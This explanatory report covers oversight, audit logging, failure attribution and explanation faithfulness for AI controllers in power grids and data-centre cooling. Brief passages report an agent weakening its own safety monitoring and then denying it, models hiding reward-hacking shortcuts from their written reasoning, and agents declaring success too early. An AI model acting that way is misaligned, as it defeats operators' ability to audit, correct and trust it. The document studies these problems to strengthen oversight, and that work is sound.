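The Act does not require full human adaptability. It does not generally require a person to approve each action, which is reasonable for frequent small adjustments. It also does not explicitly require that the operators on duty be able to run the plant with the AI off. The closest requirement is a way to stop the AI safely, but if the AI helps to balance a grid, someone or something else must take over that work when it stops. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions also excludes infrastructure systems, so a customer who loses power can't use it to ask why.

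Providers and deployers of AI at every risk level already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". The 2026 amendments clarify that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. Knowing how an LLM can fail is useful to operators, but it doesn't teach them how to run the equipment themselves, such as how to set a coolant temperature.

Systems already in use before December 2027 are also exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Union extends the exemption to later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A private utility that installed an agentic controller in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years. It might lose the exemption by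 replacing the LLM or adding an agent, if regulators treated that as a significant change. This gives owners a reason to put off improvements.

### Advice and orders in the United States

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Its November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations was advisory, but its existing standards already require certified operators in the control rooms that run the grid, whatever software those operators use. A utility that handed switching decisions to an agent would still need qualified people on shift. This requirement gives the demand for capable operators legal force, though a certificate doesn't prove that someone can take over from a particular AI without warning.

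The CISA guidance followed about a year later, and in April 2026 NIST announced a guide of its own. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes this guide, a planned supplement to NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The document is a concept note that outlines what the guide should cover and asks for contributions. It lists explainability, deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the needs of critical infrastructure. Graceful degradation means a system loses performance gradually when conditions worsen, instead of failing all at once. One example in the note is an AI optimiser that does this openly and alerts its human supervisors so they can take further measures.

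Deterministic behaviour, where the same inputs always produce the same output, is hard to get from LLMs because developers usually build some randomness into their answers. Reducing the randomness helps, but a model can still repeat the same mistake every time. It makes more sense to demand determinism from the software that checks an LLM's proposals and from the fallback. For an audit, a log of the LLM's original answer is more useful than the ability to generate it again.

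On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it within 60 days. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission is concerned about risks including invented answers, lack of transparency, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". It plans to compare the utilities' procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must say whether they use generative AI or older machine learning, and must report twice a year.

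The order requires utilities to report, but it doesn't tell them how to design a controller. Its audits cover the company and its procedures, not individual decisions, so a utility could file a complete inventory and still be unable to reconstruct why an agent opened a breaker. The inventory is still a necessary first step, because a regulator can't ask for the records of a system it doesn't know about. The uses Utility Dive describes, including customer service, equipment inspection and outage prediction, are mostly far from direct control, so New York can set expectations before utilities let agents operate equipment.

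### The case against strict oversight

Critics of strict oversight can point out that power systems often act faster than people can, and that nobody could approve a protection relay's decision in time. Slower processes can still require too many approvals. If a controller acts every five minutes and each approval takes one minute, an operator would spend almost five hours a day on approvals. Many operators would soon click "approve" without looking. If the AI is better than the operator at preventing overloads, waiting for approval could cause the outage that the rule was meant to prevent.

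A rough calculation shows when approval is worth the wait. Let $p$ be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, $c$ the share of harmful actions that the operator would catch, $H$ the cost of the harm and $D$ the average cost of asking, including delays and good actions wrongly rejected. Approval pays when

$$p\,c\,H > D.$$

Suppose 1% of proposals are harmful and the operator catches half of them. If a bad coolant setpoint costs $1,000, requiring approval saves an average of $5 per proposal, which may not cover the operator's time. If a bad switching command costs $1 million, it saves $5,000 per proposal. These figures are invented, but they show why one rule for every action would be a mistake. Requiring approval also saves little if the operator no longer knows enough to catch errors.

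The objection about speed is weaker for LLM agents because they are slow too. Neither an agent nor an operator can respond within milliseconds, and both have time to respond if a problem allows half an hour. The objection is strongest for problems that need an answer within a minute or two. For these, owners can still make the decision themselves by authorising certain actions in advance, as grid engineers already do with automatic schemes that disconnect a generator when a particular line fails.

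With a controller as fast as the decision transformer, a person could only set its limits beforehand and review its actions afterwards. Good records matter more in this case because they replace approval at the time. Logging an action also needn't delay it, so the complaint that oversight is too slow applies to approving each action, and hardly at all to audit trails or to keeping operators trained.

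The possible loss of reliability is a harder objection to answer. Tight limits block an AI's best actions as well as its worst, and a rule that favoured readable models could exclude one that performed better. DeepMind accepted some loss of performance when it restricted its cooling controller to a narrower operating range, but the main effect was higher electricity use. On a grid, similar restrictions could lead to an outage that a less restricted AI would have prevented.

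Utilities could estimate how much the limits on an AI worsen the response to disturbances by running it in shadow mode, without control of any equipment. After a real disturbance, engineers could simulate the effects of the AI's choices and compare them with what the operators achieved. If the AI did better across many disturbances, the utility would have good grounds for relaxing the limits. Making that case would require the same detailed records that regulators want for investigating failures.

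## What must be recorded, and how several agents complicate it

Legal logging requirements let the owner decide much of what a record contains. An outside auditor needs enough detail to reconstruct why the controller made a single decision, such as closing a valve at 02:14, without relying on the operator's memory or the controller's own explanation.

### The record of one decision

| Field | What the record holds | A question it settles |
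|---|---|---|
| Time | Times of readings, messages and commands, from synchronised clocks | Did the command come before the alarm? |
| Sensor inputs | Raw readings with units, and any mark that a value is old or doubtful | Was the temperature reading wrong, or only the response to it? |
| Versions | The model, prompt, settings and rules in force | Had anyone changed the controller since it last worked? |
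| Messages | Everything each agent received, as well as what it sent | Which agent left out the warning? |
| Tool calls | Arguments, results, errors and timeouts | Did the solver get the right problem? |
| Gate's verdict | Acceptance or refusal, and the rule behind it | Did a check fail, or was there no check? |
| Approver | A person or a standing authorisation, tied to the exact command | Who agreed to this? |
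| Physical outcome | Measured valve positions, temperatures or line flows afterwards | Did the equipment obey? |

Logs often omit the inputs each agent received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected complete records of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. An LLM that searched the full records identified the responsible component in 66% of cases and the decisive step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the rates fell to 54% and 17%.

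Data on the physical outcome has to come from a sensor. IBM and UC Berkeley examined 310 records of agents doing IT operations and found that the strongest predictor of failure was incorrect verification, with agents declaring success too early. An agent's message that it has lowered the temperature is therefore poor evidence that the temperature fell.

Approvals need similar precision. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a control-room assistant built around a simulation of the Greek transmission grid. When an operator approves an action, the software issues a single-use token that is valid only for that user, session, tool and set of arguments, so approval to open one breaker can't be used to open another.

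The log should also record refusals and inaction. If a controller leaves the setpoint unchanged while servers overheat, an auditor will find no wrong command, so every cycle needs an entry. Limited storage is a weak reason to omit entries. If eight agents each log 20 kilobytes of text every five minutes, they produce about 17 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

### Clocks and the 2003 blackout

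At 14:14 on the day of the August 2003 blackout, a programming error stalled the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, without alerting the operators. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the area's high-voltage lines touched trees and tripped. Other grid operators telephoned about problems, but FirstEnergy's staff saw no matching alarms and discounted some of the calls. The utility's computer staff restarted a failed server at 15:08 without checking with the control room that the alarms were working again.

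An AI controller's log can stop without anyone noticing. A simple precaution is a heartbeat, an entry written at fixed intervals even when nothing happens. Separate equipment raises an alarm if an entry is missing.

The investigators then had to put more than 800 events in order, most of them from within about seven minutes. Some recorders had clocks that nobody had set to standard time, and some computers had fallen behind and stamped events late, so the investigators had to compare recordings of the same event from different places before they could analyse its causes.

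The equipment determines how accurate the clocks must be. A protection relay can act in 16 milliseconds, so a clock that is off by 100 milliseconds can make an effect appear to come before its cause. An error of a second does little harm for a coolant setpoint that changes every five minutes.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Al-Refai and colleagues call for tamper-evident logs, meaning logs in which later changes can be detected. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find a different record with the same code. In a chain, each code also covers the previous one:

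$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the new record, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous code, $\|$ means joined end to end and $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256.

In a toy version, each code is the last three digits of $7h_{i-1}+r_i$, where $h_{i-1}$ is the previous code, $r_i$ is the current record and $h_0 = 0$. If the records are three coolant setpoints in tenths of a degree, 221, 224 and 260, the codes are 221, 771 and 657. If someone later changes 224 to 214, the codes become 221, 761 and 587, and the last one no longer matches the stored 657. A forger could restore the match here by also changing 260 to 330, but finding such a replacement is infeasible with SHA-256.

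Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can still recompute every code in it. The owner therefore has to copy the latest code every few minutes to somewhere the controller can't alter it, such as a server run by an auditor. After that, the only entries a forger can change undetected are those made since the last copy.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when an agent wrote it, or that every event has an entry. To check either, an auditor needs records from other equipment, such as a valve controller's own list of the commands it received. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened its own safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, which is a good reason to keep logs where agents can't alter them. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for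 security teams in finance that separates the log from the agents, though it has not been validated in production. Each specialist agent has its own instructions and permitted tools, but shared software outside the agents controls storage, permissions and the audit log. That software also logs every request it refuses and the rule the request broke.

Each agent needs its own login that no other agent can use. If all the agents share one, the log shows only that "the AI" changed a setpoint. Even with separate logins, logs can be misleading in the cooling design of Naug and colleagues, because the sensor agent sends every command to the equipment. The valve's log would name the sensor agent even when another agent made the decision, so each command should also include the ID number of the decision that led to it.

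### Tracing a fault through a cooling log

Suppose a cabinet's second group of servers overheats one night. The entries below are invented, but the agents have the same roles as in the cooling design, with an action gate added.

| Entry | Time | Identity | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 02:10:00.2 | Power-meter interface | Request for group 2's load timed out. Returned the last stored value, 22 kW, measured at 02:05, marked "old" |
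| 102 | 02:10:00.9 | Sensor agent, version 3.2 | Sent loads of 22, 22 and 34 kW to the control agent, with no mark |
| 103 | 02:10:03.4 | Control agent, version 1.8 | Received entry 102. Proposed valve openings of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.45 |
| 104 | 02:10:03.5 | Action gate, rule set 12 | Accepted, all openings within limits. Standing approval from the shift engineer |
| 105 | 02:10:04.1 | Sensor agent, version 3.2 | Sent the openings to the valves, citing entry 103 |
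| 106 | 02:10:06.0 | Valve controller | Measured openings of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.45 |
| 107 | 02:14:30.0 | Thermometer | Group 2 at 41 °C, above its warning temperature of 40 °C |

The auditor starts from the overheating and works backwards. Entry 106 shows that the valves moved as commanded, which rules out a stuck valve. The gate applied its rules correctly, but none of them covered the age of a reading. The control agent gave group 2 the smallest share of coolant, which was defensible for a load of 22 kilowatts. But the computing scheduler's records show that a large job had started on those servers at 02:07, so the true load was much higher.

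Comparing entries 101 and 102 shows that the meter interface marked the reading as old, but the sensor agent passed on the number without the mark. The configuration history shows that an engineer installed version 3.2 of the sensor agent the previous afternoon, and older logs show that version 3.1 passed such marks on. The auditor can now ask the engineer about the change to the sensor agent.

If the log held only the agents' messages, entry 101 would be missing. The 22-kilowatt reading would then look like a meter fault, and the owner might replace a meter that had just been slow to respond.

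### Running the decision again

The auditor has a plausible explanation but has not shown that the missing mark changed the control agent's choice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that an auditor cannot tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside it by reading a finished record. They recommend restoring the agent's situation just before the decision, changing only the suspected cause and letting the agent continue.

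That requires a faithful replay, which is difficult with LLMs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a model hosted by another company, and the answers differed in all four comparisons. A model they ran themselves reproduced all 34 of its answers. The sample is small, but a utility that wants exact replay has good reason to run its own copy of the model and keep old versions.

Saving the visible state may not be enough to reproduce a run. In another of their tests, tools failed at random, and the saved state left out the position of the random-number generator. Restored copies all agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20%. An auditor who ran the copy twice and got the same result could wrongly conclude that the replay was accurate. Saving the generator's position fixed the problem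 in every case.

When exact replay is impossible, an auditor can repeat the decision many times and compare how often it goes wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with single agents that repair software. From many points in each failed run, they restarted the agent repeatedly and measured its chance of success. If $V(h_t)$ is that chance after step $t$, the step's contribution to the failure is

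$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t).$$

Suppose the control agent protects group 2 in 19 of 20 trials when the reading carries its mark, but in only 3 of 20 when it doesn't. Losing the mark then cuts the chance of a safe decision from about 95% to 15%, which is strong evidence that the loss mattered. The method can also divide responsibility among several steps.

This takes a lot of work, since Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 restarts per failed run. They could also reconstruct only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, because the others contained values that changed each time. Nobody can return a power plant to its state at 02:10, so the auditor also has to make do with a digital twin.

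### How often people and models find the culprit

Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. The main benchmark for it, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of LLM agents, mostly on general tasks such as finding information on the web. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the first published accuracies for identifying the responsible step were 25.5% and 8.8% on the benchmark's two parts.

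Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks several recent models to read the logs directly. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has an LLM map which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces the failure back through that map. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model on an LLM's internal signals to rank the steps.

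| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, shorter logs (about 9 steps) | Claude Opus 5, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 67% | 51% |
| Who&When, longer logs (about 29 steps) | Claude Opus 5, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 82% | 36% |
| Who&When, shorter logs | ReCast, by Jin and colleagues | not reported | 45% |
| Who&When, longer logs | ReCast, by Jin and colleagues | not reported | 33% |
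| Who&When, all logs | DeFA, by Deng and colleagues | 72% | 53% |
| Deliberately inserted errors | DeFA, by Deng and colleagues | 85% | 80% |
| Deliberately inserted errors | ReCast, by Jin and colleagues | not reported | 91% |

The last two rows use parts of *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators replayed the start of a successful run and then inserted an error, so they knew where the failure began. An inserted error is probably easier to spot than a natural one, which can look plausible until its effects appear several steps later, so those scores are a poor guide to real incidents. The longer-log result for Opus 5 also seems to rest on only 28 logs, judging by the size of the gaps between the models' scores.

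Methods for finding the decisive step in a failure can score well because of how the failures were labelled. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents and found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, without reading anything. Most of those agents had given up, and the labelling rule placed such failures near the end. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures.

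Human judgements are also an imperfect reference. In the first round of labelling by Chen and colleagues, the experts' agreement was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They also needed a rule for mistakes that a later agent should have caught, and chose to blame the later agent. Under that rule, if the gate in the cooling log had been required to reject old readings, the auditor would blame the gate instead of the sensor agent.

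Shen and colleagues compared judgements about which step caused a failure with their measured drops in the chance of success. Four LLM judges gave 188 answers about failed runs, and only 7 named the step with the largest drop. About two thirds of the steps they named showed no drop. A human annotator did somewhat better, but half of the ten labels tested were also on steps with no drop. These were long software tasks, and a cooling decision with seven entries should be easier to judge. A utility should still treat a verdict on an incident as a lead to investigate, whether it comes from an LLM or from an engineer who has only read the log.

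Sometimes a failure isn't caused by an agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises investigators to rule out faults in the test and its surroundings before blaming an agent, and to leave a case unresolved when the evidence fits several causes. In a plant, those surroundings include drifting sensors and badly written limits. It is awkward to tell a regulator that the cause is unresolved, but confidently naming the wrong cause could lead the owner to replace the wrong part.

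### Is a team easier to audit than one network?

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues for dividing a controller into parts. Clear responsibilities confine faults and make them easier to diagnose, and narrow permissions limit the damage. The cooling log supports this, because the auditor found the fault by comparing two short entries. Separate permissions also reduce the number of agents that could have caused a fault. For example, an agent that can only write explanations cannot have moved a valve itself.

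But the owner of a single neural network could have found the same fault by logging its inputs. The log would have included the 22-kilowatt reading, and the meter's record would have shown that the reading was old. A team has the advantage when a fault passes through a readable message between the measurement and the action. If the control agent had instead received the correct load and still sent group 2 too little coolant, the team's log would identify the control agent, but its choice would be as hard to explain as the network's.

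A team also creates more places to look. If any agent can message any other, $n$ agents have

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible pairs. The seven agents in the cooling design could form 21 pairs, and adding an eighth would make 28. Owners can keep this under control by restricting who talks to whom. The fixed order of the six agents in *DCcluster-Opt*, for example, leaves an auditor six hand-offs to check instead of 15 pairs.

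Errors in shared memory are harder to contain because they can affect decisions made days later. Suppose a maintenance agent writes "pump B is unreliable" after one bad reading. For the next week, other agents may route coolant around pump B without mentioning the note. An auditor can find the source only if the log shows which agent wrote the note, the evidence for it and every decision for which an agent read it. Fatouros and colleagues would require human review before agents add to the organisation's long-term memory. This would slow the spread of a bad note, but a reviewer might still approve it by mistake.

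A system of several agents can fail even when no single step is faulty. Suppose servers are at 35 °C with a limit of 40 °C, and three agents act at the same moment. One raises the coolant setpoint to save power, another slows a pump to protect its bearings, and a third slows the tower fans because the night is cool. Each change adds 2 °C, and each agent checks only that 37 °C is safe, but together the changes take the servers to 41 °C. Cancelling any one of them would have kept the temperature at 39 °C, so replaying the incident without each change in turn would implicate all three agents equally. The fault is in the design, which lacks a shared budget for such changes. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that coordination breakdowns and weaknesses in system design do as much harm as errors by individual models.

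The attribution studies don't show that teams of agents are easier to audit than single agents. Chen and colleagues tested two multi-agent systems and one single-agent system, whose planning and tool-using modules they treated as separate components. Their method identified the responsible component in 64% of the single-agent system's failures and 67% of each multi-agent system's. It found the decisive step in about 30% of failures for all three. The systems did different tasks, so this is only weak evidence that failures are equally easy to trace in both kinds of system.

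Much of the benefit attributed to teams of agents may come from ordinary software placed around the model. The Greek grid assistant uses one LLM, which can only request approved tools. Software outside the LLM checks each request, logs it and inserts the numbers that the operator sees. In all 1,416 test runs with four different LLMs, the log showed that the assistant used only permitted tools, stayed within its step limit, obtained approval where required and displayed only numbers from the grid software. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the protective software, the same model proceeded without approval in all 45 runs that required it. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

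A matched trial could therefore compare how easy one agent and a team of agents are to audit, with the same checks and logging for both. Engineers would plant some faults and recreate others from past incidents, and auditors who didn't know the answers would try to trace them. No such test has yet been reported for any of the cooling or grid teams described here.

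## Whether an agent's explanation gives the real reason

A log can show what a controller measured and did, but an operator who wants to dispute a setpoint also needs to know why the controller chose it. Control-room software can display the rule that produced the setpoint, a simplified copy of a controller too complicated to read, or a language model's explanation of the action.

The only explanation certain to give the real reason is a readable rule that is itself the controller. When trim and respond lowers the coolant setpoint by 0.6 °C because one cabinet is in its warning band, nothing else in the software could have caused the change. An auditor still has to check the sensor and ask whether the rule is good. A simplified copy of a controller can suggest a reason, but it can't prove that the original acted on that reason, because the copy didn't make the choice. A text explanation proves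 even less, because an LLM can write a fluent one without any information about how the controller works.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, such as whether the wet-bulb temperature is above 15 °C, with an action at the end of every route. Good trees are hard to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore used a trained neural network as the tree's teacher. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

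1. Run the network in simulation and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Weight each state by how much a mistake there could cost, using $\tilde\ell(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$. Here $V(s)$ is the total reward expected if the network stays in charge, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total expected if action $a$ comes first and the network then takes over.
3. Draw a training set from the records, picking heavily weighted states more often.
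4. Fit a tree to that set with a standard algorithm.
5. Let the tree control the simulation, and label every state it reaches with the action the network would have taken. Add these to the records and repeat from step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weights matter because a small tree will inevitably make some mistakes. Almost any valve setting will do when servers are idle, but a bad one can overheat them during a heavy job. Letting the tree take control matters because its small mistakes can lead to states the network never visited.

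Bastani and colleagues proved some properties of trees that acted as controllers themselves. In a simplified version of the video game Pong, their software searched all the starting positions they allowed and found one from which the tree would lose. After making the paddle slightly longer, they proved that the tree never lost. For a cooling plant, software could check every route through a tree to prove that none ends in a coolant setpoint above 30 °C. Proving that the servers never exceed 40 °C would also require an accurate model of the plant. Neither proof would apply to the network that the tree copies.

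Naug and colleagues adapted VIPER to their cooling policies. They describe collecting states only from the network's own runs, which leaves out the rounds with the tree in control. Their training method doesn't produce $Q$, so they use the log-probability weights given earlier for the LLM copies. For a setpoint on a scale from −1 to 1, with a bell-shaped spread $\sigma$ around the chosen value $\mu$, the weight is

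$$\frac{(1+|\mu|)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the spread is the same in every state, as the training settings suggest, a setpoint at either end of the scale gets four times the weight of one in the middle, regardless of how serious a mistake would be.

The table compares the resulting trees with the original network and the trim-and-respond rules. Higher rewards are better. The figures for the rules come from a separate test, so small differences mean little.

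| Controller | Average reward, towers | Average reward, cabinets |
|---|---|---|
| Original neural network | 397.39 | 1,721.82 |
| Trees trained on weighted states | 370.19 | 1,695.06 |
| Trees trained on equally weighted states | 365.46 | 1,537.22 |
| Trim-and-respond rules | 360.17 | 1,697.08 |

The weighted tower tree kept only about a quarter of the network's lead over the rules. Weighting helped the cabinet trees a great deal, but they still did no better than the rules. Naug and colleagues are therefore too generous in concluding that the trees match the performance of reinforcement learning.

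The cabinet policy needed one decision tree for the coolant setpoint and flow and another for the valves. The share of coolant that the valve tree assigned to the second blade group differed from the network's by 0.28 on average. If the network gives that group 61% of the coolant and the tree would have given it 33%, the path through the tree explains an action the controller did not take.

The tower tree is a closer copy, with an average error of about 0.12 °C. Its first five or six questions are mostly about the wet-bulb temperature and the temperature of the water leaving the towers. This fits the physics, since evaporation cannot cool the water below the wet-bulb temperature. An operator can trace any one decision through at most 17 questions, but few would want to review all 848 possible endings.

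An owner who wanted the real reasons for tower setpoints could put this tree in charge and accept the lower reward. A tree optimised directly, rather than copied from another policy, might do better. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) takes this approach and finds that VIPER's trees, which are copies, don't achieve the best performance for their size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that a copied tree performs poorly when it approximates the original policy badly, which seems to be the problem with the valves.

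### How experts judged the LLM's explanations

Naug and colleagues also gave LLMs the cabinet readings and the network's action and asked them to explain the action in words. People who knew the field then judged whether each explanation agreed with the readings and the action, covered every part of the action, and was factually and theoretically correct. Naug and colleagues call the first criterion "faithfulness", but an explanation can meet it and still give the wrong reason. The LLMs had no access to the network's weights, so they could only guess at its reasons from the readings and the action.

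The paper gives two judged examples but doesn't report scores, the number of judges or how often they agreed. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *LLM Explanation and Guidance Evaluation* adds nine more. The company chose the examples to showcase the LLM's abilities, so they can't show how often its explanations are wrong. In their comments, the experts approve of ten of the eleven explanations.

Some of that approval is hard to defend. In one case, the servers were cool but the network had set a high pump pressure. The LLM suggested that the network was responding to a condition elsewhere in the data centre, and the expert called this "insightful and plausible". But the network receives only the temperatures and heat loads of the cabinet's blade groups, so it couldn't have responded to anything else.

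In another approved example, the LLM criticised the network for sending 74% of the coolant to a group that was "one of the coldest". According to the readings, this group was the warmest of the three and had the largest heat load. The expert also approved two explanations that contradict each other. One blames wasteful overcooling on a very low pressure setting and recommends raising it, while the other blames it on a very high setting and recommends lowering it. More pressure pushes more coolant through the cabinet, so the first recommendation would have increased the waste.

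Naug and colleagues acknowledge that the LLM often doesn't explain some of the numbers. Their other examples, which have no expert comments, also contain simple errors. One explanation gives the coolant flow as 28.11 kilograms per second, but the network had set it to 27.87. Another presents a warmer coolant setpoint as a way "to handle heat stress", although warmer coolant removes less heat.

Using a different LLM can change the explanation completely. When two models described the same cooling system in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *LLM Agentic Explainable Control*, Llama 3.1 reported stable temperatures and recommended monitoring, while Qwen 3-8B reported that one cabinet was 13.62 °C below its target. Qwen then recommended running the cooling towers harder, partly to reduce the risk of overcooling, even though this would make the overcooling worse.

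### An explanation that contradicts the valves

The readings and valve commands in the earlier message-by-message sequence come from one of the paper's two judged examples, and they are enough to check the LLM's explanation. The table shows them beside a simple heat balance for the coolant flow of 25.5 kilograms per second. The heat balance assumes that the coolant is water and that conditions are steady.

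| Blade group | Temperature | Heat load | Share of coolant | Coolant warms by | Share the LLM recommended | Coolant would warm by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.1 °C | 21.6 kW | 0.19 | 1.1 °C | 0.10 | 2.0 °C |
| 2 | 33.6 °C | 44.8 kW | 0.61 | 0.7 °C | 0.61 | 0.7 °C |
| 3 | 36.6 °C | 33.7 kW | 0.20 | 1.6 °C | 0.29 | 1.1 °C |

According to the LLM, group 2 was relatively cool, so the controller could move cooling capacity "toward more loaded or hotter branches". Group 2 was indeed the coolest, but it also had the highest heat load and received three times as much coolant as either of the other groups, the opposite of what the LLM described.

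Even on the more charitable reading, in which "more loaded" refers to group 2 itself, the explanation makes no sense, because it gives group 2's coolness as the reason for sending it more coolant. The explanation should therefore have failed the test of agreeing with the readings and the action. Yet the expert called it "one of the better examples" and credited it with explaining all three groups, although it gives no reason for group 1's share.

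The LLM also wrote that the action served energy efficiency and global decarbonisation. But the blade-group reward doesn't include energy use, so any saving was incidental.

The expert also praised the LLM's recommendation. It would help group 3, the hottest, by taking coolant from group 1, but group 1 would then have the least coolant relative to its heat. Group 2 was the obvious group to take coolant from, because it had 61% of the coolant and 45% of the heat. An operator who trusted the text wouldn't consider group 2, because the text implies that the controller had already moved coolant away from it.

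The network probably gave group 2 the most coolant because of its heat load, since this type of policy tends to open valves further for busier groups. But nobody has tested whether heat load was the reason for this decision.

### Whether an LLM's own reasoning is more reliable

The control agent in the cooling design is an LLM that chooses the setpoint itself. This probably doesn't make it better able to explain the choice, because it learned to copy RL actions that came without reasons.

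Many newer LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning includes what influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a user's suggested answer, and check whether the model mentions the hint when it changes the model's choice. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it changed the answer. Young reports that a similar test in 2025 found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rates depend on how the reasoning is classified, and three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

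A keyword search showed that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. An operator who sees only the final answer may therefore miss the influence of something such as a note from the previous shift that recommends 22 °C. A utility should log the full reasoning wherever the model's provider makes it available.

Even when the reasoning is complete, readers can't easily tell which parts mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each step of their solutions to maths problems and measured how the chance of reaching the same answer changed. In one solution, two steps both began with text about a possible error by the model. One left this chance unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. LLM judges that read the text identified the important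 steps better than a simple baseline, but were still far from reliable.

Du and colleagues also found that answers to easy problems often contained no step that changed the outcome, while answers to the hardest problems almost always had at least one. They cite earlier evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. If that holds for infrastructure, an agent's reasoning about how to reroute power after two line failures may be more informative than its reasons for a routine valve adjustment, because the model may have settled the routine decision before writing anything. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites evidence that this happens, including cases where models retrieve an answer and then make up a plausible justification for it.

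Training can make the written reasoning less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not used for any production model. The run put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, so openly discussing a shortcut could lower its reward. During training, words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the pressure caused the model to mention them less.

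If a utility penalised an agent whenever its reasoning mentioned ignoring an alarm, the agent might learn to stop mentioning alarms in its reasoning but continue to ignore them.

A model's written reasoning can also become misleading without any penalty aimed at it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used a common penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. The model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

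Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI planned to use a technique called recurrent depth in its Astra model. The technique lets the model do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps, so an auditor would have no text to read for that part.

### Explanations that operators can test

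An explanation doesn't have to be complete or faithful to be useful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can still help people detect dangerous behaviour, even if it doesn't match the model's internal computation. A text explaining another controller's action can be useful in the same way. In one of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's examples, the LLM flagged the network's extremely cold coolant setpoint for lightly loaded servers that were already cool, and recommended raising it. The advice was sound, and an operator could check it by measuring temperatures. The expert attributed the setpoint to a failure to adapt, but the network's reward always favoured cooler servers, so it was probably doing what its designers had trained it to do.

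Owners can make explanations more useful by requiring claims that the plant's data could prove wrong. In the example with three blade groups, a testable explanation would be "Group 2 gets 61% of the coolant because it has the highest heat load, and it will stay below 36 °C for the next ten minutes." Software can check the heat load against the power meter, the 61% against the measured valve opening, and the prediction against the thermometer ten minutes later.

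No sensor measures a reason, so the word "because" needs a different test. *Position* (2026) describes one for LLMs, in which a tester changes the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. For the cooling network, an engineer could lower group 2's heat load from 45 to 22 kilowatts in a copy of the recorded readings, leave the other values alone and run the network again. The heat load mattered if group 2's share falls well below 61%, but the explanation is wrong or incomplete if the share hardly changes. To test the LLM's original claim, the engineer would raise group 2's temperature instead. The network is small enough for the engineer to run thousands of these tests in seconds, without touching any equipment.

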